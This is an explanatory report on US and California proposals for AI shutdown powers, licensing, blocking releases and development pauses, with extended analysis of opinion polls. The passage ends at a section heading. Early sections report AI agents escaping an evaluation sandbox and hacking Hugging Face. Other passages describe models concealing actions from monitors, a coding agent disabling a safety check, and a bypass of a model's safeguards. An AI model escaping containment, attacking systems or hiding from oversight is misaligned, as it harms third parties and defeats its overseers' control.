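In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had breached its security. The agent ran on a combination of OpenAI's GPT and an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation that measured models' hacking ability by prompting them to attempt complex attacks. The models escaped the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised stronger protections for future training and evaluations.

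The other event was a shutdown. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model would then identify security vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them.

The controls applied only to foreign nationals. *The Captured Exception*, a Substack essay, describes the order as a one-page letter that required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's non-citizen engineers, could use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored access.

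The government could thus already interrupt access to a frontier model within hours, using a law written for exports. This required no new technology, because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. But the law was a poor fit, and an order aimed at some users cut off all of them. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a broader criticism by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. He argued that the government can exert great power over frontier AI in the name of national security, but that no coherent body of law sets out when, or by what standard, it should.

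### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to order them to do so.

The bill covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has duties if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Because these tests apply to operators, a company that built a very successful product on someone else's model could also have duties.

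The revenue test may leave a gap for new models. If "such technology" means a particular model, the bill would not cover a model released this year until next year, because that model had no revenue last year. On that reading, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, and regulators could fix it.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, and shut it down completely. They would also have to be able to suspend individual accounts that they or DHS identified as risky. They would have to report serious incidents to DHS within 15 days of learning of them.

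The bill would leave much of the detail to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that protects computer networks and critical infrastructure. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, CISA would update the definitions of covered companies and systems. It would also write the rules on shutdown capability. In doing so, it would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow a model down, disable one ability or move users to an earlier version. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary technical standards for shutdown, so companies could face the requirement three months before they have guidance on how to meet it.

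The bill does little about models with public weights. A company that only publishes weights has no duties. A company that also hosts the model would have to be able to shut down its hosted service, but the bill doesn't specify what it should do about downloaded copies. When CISA updates the definitions, it would merely have to consider how a company makes its weights available.

#### When the government could step in

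DHS could issue an order once it determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
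- People lose control of the system, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Incidents during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing don't count.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, so investigators could study what went wrong and the company could later restart the model. It would also have to notify users where feasible. DHS would check that the company had complied and report to Congress.

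Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company just above the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, one day of defiance could cost about two weeks' revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the same penalty would be about a seventh of one day's revenue. The largest companies could afford to pay for some time, although DHS could also ask the Attorney General to take them to court.

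#### Whether the bill fits the events behind it

Rep. Ted Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems caused by both the break-in and the Anthropic episode. Neither incident would likely have allowed DHS to order a shutdown.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill's exception for red-teaming arguably stopped applying when the agents escaped, because the environment was no longer controlled, but the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. The draft on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the sponsors had probably settled most of the wording before they knew what had happened.

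In the Anthropic case, the government was reacting to a weakness in a model's safeguards. The bill doesn't count such a weakness as an incident unless somebody exploits it and causes deaths or large losses, or the model acts against its developer's intentions. The bill also leaves export-control law unchanged, so a future administration could issue another order like the one in June and bypass the new procedures.

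### Support in Washington

Five advocacy groups backed the bill when it was introduced: the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that no existing law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. ControlAI's US director, Connor Leahy, supported the bill as a step towards dealing with the risk of human extinction from AI. Moran made a milder case, saying that AI should keep advancing and that people should keep the ability to control what they build.

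Lieu's office also cited AIPI's poll, writing that 86% of voters support "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". That overstates the result, because voters were responding to a general statement about the most powerful systems. The bill excludes some of those systems and gives a federal department powers the poll did not mention.

Campaigners have tried to turn general support into pressure on Congress. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, for example, asks people to contact their representatives about the bill. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said on CNBC that Congress needed to pass it that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights to themselves, so these are the models a shutdown order can reach.

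In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

Lieu would be in a stronger position to do so because House Democrats, who will hold the majority in January, elected him caucus chair in November, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu expects more AI hearings and votes under Democratic control. Lieu also planned to release a wider bill on safety, testing and disclosure before the end of 2026.

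### California's recommendations

California was working on its own shutdown power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill containing a shutdown clause in 2024, then signed an executive order on AI safety in September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and to AI agents that worked alone or together to defeat companies' security protocols.

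Newsom appointed four experts to advise the state: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. One proposal before them would require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for frontier models, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

California published its recommendations on 18 November. They would require companies to develop containment protocols for shutting down their models, have those protocols verified, and obey state orders for an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use this power when companies refused to contain a system themselves, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous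 OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article in Lost Coast Outpost.

The California plan is stricter than the federal bill in two ways. It would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, whereas the federal bill requires them to maintain that ability and provides for an inspection only after an emergency order. California would also cut the time for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Officials cannot respond to an incident they haven't heard about, and the federal bill's reporting rule would let a company leave DHS uninformed for two weeks.

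None of the recommendations is law yet. Newsom presented them as a blueprint for state legislation, and lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". In the same week, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

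### Who decides, and on what grounds

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticize these proposals in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in October by the legal publication Lawfare. They argue that it is still dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The Lieu-Moran bill at least partly answers each question, though some of its answers are open to objection.

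The bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who has to consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement. All three serve under the president. No judge has to approve an order beforehand. A company can ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force, and the request fails if DHS doesn't reply within five days. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. An administration in a dispute with an AI company could therefore take the company's main product offline before a court had examined the evidence.

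The argument for this arrangement is that a model attacking other computers could do great damage while lawyers prepared for a hearing. Lieu also argues that the bill gives the government "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The bill is clearer on both than the June letter to Anthropic, because it lists the grounds for an order, allows an appeal and requires a report to Congress. California's recommendations would limit the government's role further by letting the company act first.

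Polls offer some indirect evidence on this choice. While 86% want an off switch, only 49% in Verasight's survey would generally give the government the final say in a safety dispute with an AI company, and 59% in AIPI's own survey supported safety testing by government experts. If asked, a majority would probably also support giving DHS control of the switch, but well under 86%.

The scope of a shutdown order would depend on the case. Lieu's office says the response would match the severity of the incident, and the bill's proportionality requirement supports this. An order to suspend a few accounts, for example, would be modest. But proportionality is a loose standard, and DHS would be the first to interpret it.

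The grounds for an order are the weakest part of the bill, because three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm. For example, a coding agent might turn off a safety check without permission because the check stops it from finishing a task. The bill counts unauthorised changes to safety restrictions as losing control, so DHS could issue an order even if nobody was hurt, although the order would have to be mild to be proportionate. The bill also sets no standard of proof for deciding that an incident has occurred.

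The reason for such broad grounds is that a model that hides its actions from its monitors may give no further warning before it does something worse, and waiting for ten deaths would defeat the purpose of an emergency power. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The text doesn't quite do that, since DHS must find that an incident has already happened. A clearer rule might let DHS act on evidence of a serious future danger but not on a minor fault that the company has already fixed.

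A shutdown could badly disrupt a hospital or bank that has built a model into its daily work. It might lose the model with little notice, as all users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June. The bill requires CISA to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and to consider requiring companies to be able to switch users to a backup or an earlier version. The bill offers users no compensation. A shutdown mechanism would also be an attractive target for hackers, who could use it to cause the disruption the government was trying to prevent.

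Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, expects the bill to help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, arguing that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers and enter higher-stakes markets. This is a good argument for building an off switch, and it implies that many companies would want one even if no law required it. It is less relevant to whether a government department should be able to use the switch against a company's wishes.

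## Licensing and a new regulator

An off switch works only once a model is running. Licensing would involve a public body earlier, before a company releases a model or even starts building one. People who want AI under human control agree much less on which body that should be.

Polls often blur three proposals:

- A new agency would be a public body whose main job is AI. It could have strong powers, or it could do little more than publish advice.
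- Approval before release would keep a finished model off the market until a public body accepts it, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new drugs.
- A licence to develop would require permission before a company starts training a model. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, mention proposals under which only certified national AI centers could train or deploy frontier models.

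A government could adopt any of these without the others. For example, it could have an existing department approve models, or create a new agency with no power to approve anything.

A power to block releases resembles a rule requiring approval before release, except that the company may release a model unless officials act. If the regulator is short of staff, an approval rule will hold up safe models, while a blocking power will let some dangerous ones through.

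The stage at which a rule applies also matters. One of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so neither an approval rule nor a blocking power would have applied to it. A licence to develop models could have applied, if its conditions covered how companies contain models during testing.

### Polls on agencies, approval and blocking

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about government approval of advanced AI models in a poll of 1,228 people from 19 to 21 January 2025. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% chose an option that combined safety and security requirements for these models with "pre-deployment approval from a government board", which would certify that a company had properly accounted for extreme risks. Only 7% chose no regulation, which would leave responsibility with users, and 20% were unsure.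 Support was 74% among both Democrats and Republicans.

The 73% probably overstates support for the board, because the option also included safety standards. Respondents who wanted standards but disliked government approval had to accept the board or choose no regulation at all. In June 2026, AIPI asked people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, and 78% chose the standards. Mentioning a board therefore doesn't seem to deter many people, although the polls were 17 months apart and their wording differed in other ways.

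Verasight's June 2026 survey asked about blocking releases separately from other rules. It found that 80% of adults supported letting the federal government "block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk"; 45% strongly supported this and 6% strongly opposed it. Respondents could reject this power and still support other regulation, so the result is better evidence on government authority over releases than AIPI's 73%. Support was nine points lower than for independent review before deployment, which suggests that some people want outsiders to examine models but don't want the government to block releases based on the findings.

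The words "found to pose a risk" make the proposal easier to support, because they imply that someone has already established the risk. Far fewer people, 49%, would generally let the government overrule a company in a safety dispute. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, apparently in reference to that month's dispute over Anthropic's models. Of those asked, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. In practice, a regulator would mostly use a blocking power in disputed cases like this one.

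Support for an agency is also high. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). The result doesn't show which powers they want the agency to have. The word "bipartisan" probably increased support, since it suggests to voters that the other party wouldn't control the agency. It would be hard to keep the agency bipartisan. The Federal Trade Commission has seats for both parties, but in 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members.

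People's views of an agency can also depend on who runs it. In the January 2025 poll, 56% supported authorizing the US AI Safety Institute in law, including 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans. The Biden administration had created the institute, and Trump took office during the three days of polling. By June 2026, when his administration was running it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the gap between the parties had almost disappeared.

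None of these polls asked about requiring a licence to develop AI, the strictest of the three proposals. A person might want the government to stop a dangerous product from reaching the public but object to a company needing permission to do research.

### The comparison with drug regulation

Pollsters were asking about an FDA-style regulator for AI before most of the current proposals existed. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked 805 people whether they favoured a federal agency regulating the use of AI "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices", and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities put a very similar question to 2,444 adults and estimated that 70% of the public would say yes, 21% would say no and 9% wouldn't know.

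A 15-point rise in three months is possible, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development got a lot of attention. But the samples also differed. Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the whole population.

Both questions mix two of the proposals, because the FDA is both an agency and the standard example of approval before sale. A respondent could say yes with either in mind. Specifying this kind of agency seems to lower support somewhat. A November 2022 Harris-MITRE poll that Rethink Priorities cites found 82% in favour of government regulation of AI in general.

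### Who should be in charge

Most voters want someone to oversee AI, but they disagree about who it should be. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. About one in ten thought nobody should regulate it. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together, drawing the sample at random from a national voter file.

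The split is less contradictory than it appears, because the three government options together drew 61% (26 + 24 + 11), more than twice the industry's share. Voters who wanted government oversight disagreed about which part of government should provide it. Fox also left out a specialised federal agency, the option that was popular in other polls. Voters who wanted one had to choose between Congress, which would create it, and the president, who would probably appoint its leaders.

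Still, 28% choosing the industry is surprisingly high given how few people trust AI companies. Women and younger voters leaned towards the industry, while men and voters aged 65 and over leaned towards Congress. Yet Balara reports that women and voters under 30 were more likely than men and older voters to want AI development to slow down. Some of them may doubt that politicians understand the technology well enough to regulate it, and others may think that companies should fix the problems they cause. The poll doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

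Sargent and colleagues at the research organisation RAND offered respondents a wider range of institutions. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through RAND's American Life Panel and weighted the answers to match the population. They first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated this six or higher, including 48% who rated it ten.

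Respondents were then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" They chose one answer from seven, in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above.

"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Multinational and public-private partnerships came next, and more than half of the people who chose an arrangement picked one of these two. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

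Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" to mean that a person has no opinion or prefers not to answer. It could equally mean that the person distrusts every institution on the list, which would be a more serious problem for a future regulator. The question is also about running AI systems, whereas a regulator supervises the companies that run them. A respondent who wanted private firms to operate AI under a strict government licence might reasonably have answered "private firms".

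The link between the two questions is more useful. Sargent and colleagues estimated how the importance a person gave to monitoring was related to their choice of institution, holding constant age, sex, income and views on competition with China. The estimates compare each institution with "none of the above". For a multinational partnership the coefficient was 0.208 per point on the ten-point scale. Each extra point therefore multiplied the odds of choosing that option by

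*e*^0.208 ≈ 1.23,

an increase of about 23%. For the US government the increase was about 12%, and for private firms the odds fell by about 9%. People who care most about oversight are thus more likely to choose a public or shared institution, and they lean more strongly towards a shared one.

Americans support international arrangements less when a survey question includes the drawbacks, as AIPI's question on shared standards did. Even in the RAND survey, people who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. A campaign over a real treaty would probably raise that worry.

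### Trust and support for regulation

Support for AI licensing may not simply follow trust in government, even though a licence depends on officials' judgment in each case. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 US adults to study support for slowing AI development and banning certain kinds of advanced AI. The survey didn't ask about licensing, but slowing and banning AI also involve public limits on what companies may build.

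On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.1 in governments and 3.4 in companies, both below the midpoint. The analysis compared people who differed in one kind of trust but were similar in the others and in characteristics such as age, income and political orientation. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in support for slowing AI | Change in support for bans |
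|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 |

People who trusted companies more therefore wanted fewer restrictions, and people who trusted government more wanted more. But perceived risk predicted these views more strongly than any kind of trust did. When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to the analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in it was associated with increases of 0.49 in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans. The figures for trust in government fell to 0.16 and 0.12, and trust in companies no longer predicted opinions on bans.

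The result for government depends on how one measures trust. The main measure averages a question about trust with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used the trust question alone, the effect of trust shrank to 0.09 for both policies, before they added perceived risk to the analysis. The simple correlation between that question and support for slowing AI is negative, at −0.28. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and trust in AI and the companies goes with less support for restrictions. The positive effect of trust in government appears only after the analysis separates it from those other attitudes.

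The typical supporter of strict rules therefore fears AI and may not trust the government much either. This helps explain why 80% support a blocking power while 49% would give the government the final say. It also suggests that supporters of regulation may prefer fixed rules, outside experts or a right of appeal over a regulator with wide discretion, though the AIMS survey didn't test this.

### From licences to a power to block

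In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead.

The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation that September. A new, independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report harmful incidents.

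Congress did not pass it, and support for licensing faded. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Hawley and Blumenthal moved on to their bill for testing by the Energy Department, a bill that includes no independent licensing body. In September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

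That month a different group of senators came closer to agreeing on a power over releases. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most advanced models. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters report based on unnamed Senate aides and others with knowledge of the talks, gives its main terms:

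- Developers would have a "duty of care", meaning that they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of certain models that it considered unsafe.
- A company could challenge that decision in federal court.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on some of the same risks. To enforce the duty of care, the senators considered letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

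This was a much weaker form of control than the 2023 framework. A company wouldn't have needed permission to train a model or, in most cases, to release one, and none of the reported terms included a new agency. But the draft was close to the proposal that 80% of Verasight's respondents supported. It would also have let a company that disagreed with the government take the dispute to a judge, a detail the poll left open.

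The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, called for testing by scientists and experts at the national laboratories. Cruz later said he wanted a role for "independent judges". Their disagreement was much like the public's, over which experts and which part of government should be in charge.

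### What became of the draft

The talks collapsed within three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that disagreements had returned over how far the bill should go. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed there would be no committee action before the November elections.

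Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the negotiators still had no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. He had cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The House was also an obstacle. On the day the talks stalled, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

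Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes Cantwell's own six-point framework, published in October. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for frontier models, government and third-party testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. The framework has no legislative text. An aide said enforcement was still undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties. Thune was still working on a bill at that point, without Cantwell's involvement.

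Cantwell's plan would have an existing institute write the rules and several organisations share the testing. Her aide suggested that national-security experts could examine whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might be better at detecting whether agents deceive their operators. This division fits the RAND finding that people favour partnerships, but sharing the work among more organisations may make it harder to say who is responsible when a dangerous model passes the tests.

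### Objections and replies

Critics of licensing worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Large AI companies have the lawyers to influence the rules and employ many of the experts a regulator would need. They also have a motive, because a demanding licence could keep out competitors. When Altman proposed licensing in 2023, OpenAI was already a leading developer and could expect to qualify. In September 2026 OpenAI was again the most supportive of the Senate talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

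Many Americans also suspect that AI companies are shaping the rules to favour established firms. This was the most popular answer when Verasight asked about the industry's own proposals.

One reply is that a company may support a rule for self-interested reasons even though the rule is good for the public. For example, OpenAI may have supported the draft partly because it would limit state laws, but a power to block unsafe models would still be just as useful. Lawmakers can also make capture harder. The 2023 framework called for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff, and Cantwell's plan would add independent audits. Without a regulator, companies keep even more influence, as they do under the White House accord, where each one hires its own auditor. These replies defend a blocking power fairly well, but they are weaker as a defence of a licence to develop, because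 a regulator that decides who may enter the market is worth more to an established company.

Licensing could also burden small developers. A large company can spread the cost of tests, paperwork and lawyers over billions of dollars in revenue, while a start-up may have to delay its only product. The usual answer is to regulate only the most advanced models, as the Senate draft would have done. Rozen's report names three large American companies with such models: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

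This answer works best in the short term. As training becomes cheaper, smaller companies will be able to build models that only the largest could afford a few years earlier, and a fixed threshold will cover more of them. If lawmakers keep raising the threshold, models with dangerous abilities may fall below it. Models with public weights are another difficulty, because a small company can modify a powerful model that someone else trained. Cantwell's framework says federal standards would have to cover open-source models, but it leaves the details for later.

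The most common industry objection is delay. Some in the industry warn that a new agency and a government safety test could slow development and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. For comparison, the FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after it accepts the application. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a model that waited that long would be out of date by the time it reached the public.

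Voters seem willing to accept some delay. In the Fox News poll, eight in ten preferred a careful approach to developing AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But Fox didn't tell respondents how long a careful approach would take, and voters who would accept a few weeks of testing might object to ten months. Lawmakers could limit the delay by giving the regulator a deadline, after which the company may release the model. A power to block releases would avoid the queue, since officials would delay only the models that worried them. Either option would bring back the risk that a dangerous model is released before officials finish testing it.

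## Pauses, bans and limits on computing power

If officials can only block releases, companies can still build any model they like, and officials have to spot the dangerous ones in time. Under a pause or a ban, nobody may build a more powerful model until some condition is met, usually proof that it is safe. In polls from 2025 and 2026, support for stopping development ranges from 21% to 82%, depending largely on which other answers the pollster offers.

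### A ban against two alternatives

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked likely voters about three approaches to AI, two at a time. The approaches were no regulation, mandatory safety and security standards, and a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than existing ones until research had proved them safe.

- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, with 19% not sure.
- Standards beat the ban by 66% to 21%, with 13% not sure.
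- Standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, a much wider margin than the ban achieved.

Voters as a group therefore rank standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. The same people seem to have answered every question, so at least 42% of voters (63 − 21) chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. That is at least two-thirds of those who backed the ban when the alternative was no regulation.

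AIPI concludes that these voters were rejecting a lack of rules more than they were calling for prohibition. This seems right for the two-thirds, but about one voter in five still wanted the ban when standards were available. That is a sizeable minority for a policy that would stop the industry's main line of work. No regulation drew 8% when the alternative was standards and 17% when it was the ban, so a smaller group would accept rules but prefer no regulation to a ban.

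The wording probably lowered support for the ban. AIPI mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control when it described the standards, but not when it described the ban. A voter worried about bioweapons might have thought that only the standards dealt with them. Neutral wording would probably narrow the 45-point gap between the standards and the ban, but not close it.

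Bans also divide the parties more than other measures do. Given a choice between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. AIPI describes party differences as negligible and says the widest gap in its survey was 11 points, on export controls, but the gap on this question was 17 points. Republicans still preferred a ban to no regulation by more than two to one.

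### Polls that offer only a pause

Many polls ask whether people support a pause without naming an alternative, so respondents have to imagine one. Someone who expects AI companies to carry on much as they do now is choosing roughly between a ban and no regulation, while someone who expects Congress to pass a testing law is closer to choosing between a ban and standards. AIPI's results suggest that support for a pause among the same public could range from about 20% to more than 60%, depending on the alternative.

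Support is near the top of that range when the question doesn't specify the alternative. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed in July and August 2025 favored temporarily pausing work on AI that outperforms people at most tasks until there were stricter rules, while 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. These figures are close to the 63%, 17% and 19% that AIPI found when the choice was between a ban and no regulation, which suggests that many of Verasight's respondents were comparing a pause with doing nothing. The similarity could partly be coincidence, because the surveys were ten months apart and described different policies. Verasight's pause would also end once the stricter rules existed, so people who mainly wanted regulation had a good reason to support it.

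The best-known result of this kind comes from an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. The institute has a stake in these numbers because it organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses.

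Respondents rated each approach separately instead of choosing between them, so supporting a pause did not mean preferring it to regulation. At least 37% of them (73 + 64 − 100) must have supported both. The polling firm's full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that the pause ranked below three other approaches: heavily regulated development, regulation like that for pharmaceuticals and regulation like that for software. But women, people without a college degree and households earning under $50,000 all put the pause in their top three.

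When people rate each policy separately, they can support policies that contradict each other. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach. Since both had majority support, some respondents must have supported both.

### When people can choose to slow down

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University Poll gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion.

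The share who wanted to stop was less than half of what the Future of Life Institute found in 2025, even though this poll came two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, which might have been expected to increase support for a halt. Some of that difference comes from wording and sampling, but the main reason is probably that people who dislike the current pace could now say so without calling for a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans in its own September poll also wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most of CBS's respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so fear of losing control doesn't necessarily lead people to support a halt.

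| Question | Support for stopping | What else people could choose |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI: no AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% | Disagree |
| Verasight: temporary pause until stronger regulations | 67% | Oppose |
| Future of Life Institute: immediate pause until proven safe | 64% | Other approaches, each rated separately |
| AIPI: temporary ban on more powerful systems | 63% | No regulation |
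| Quinnipiac: stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% | Slow down, or two other options |
| AIPI: temporary ban on more powerful systems | 21% | Mandatory standards |

The questions cover different systems, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The gap between 82% and 21% is more informative because both figures come from the same people. The statement that 82% accepted amounts to a conditional ban, although it concerns only AI smarter than humans and doesn't mention making anything illegal. When AIPI described an actual prohibition alongside a milder policy, 21% chose the prohibition.

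In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% want companies to slow down or stop. Mandatory testing, a licence or a power to block releases could each slow companies down, so the 47% who chose "slow down" might support measures Congress has already considered. Counting them as supporters of a pause would overstate the demand for one.

People also wanted slower AI development before the incidents of 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of adults in the September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the corresponding figures in the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey were 49%, 30% and 2.5%, with 19% uncertain. Among people who gave a view, the share saying "too fast" rose from about 60% to about 65%, so most of the 15-point difference between the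 surveys could come from how they handled uncertain people.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

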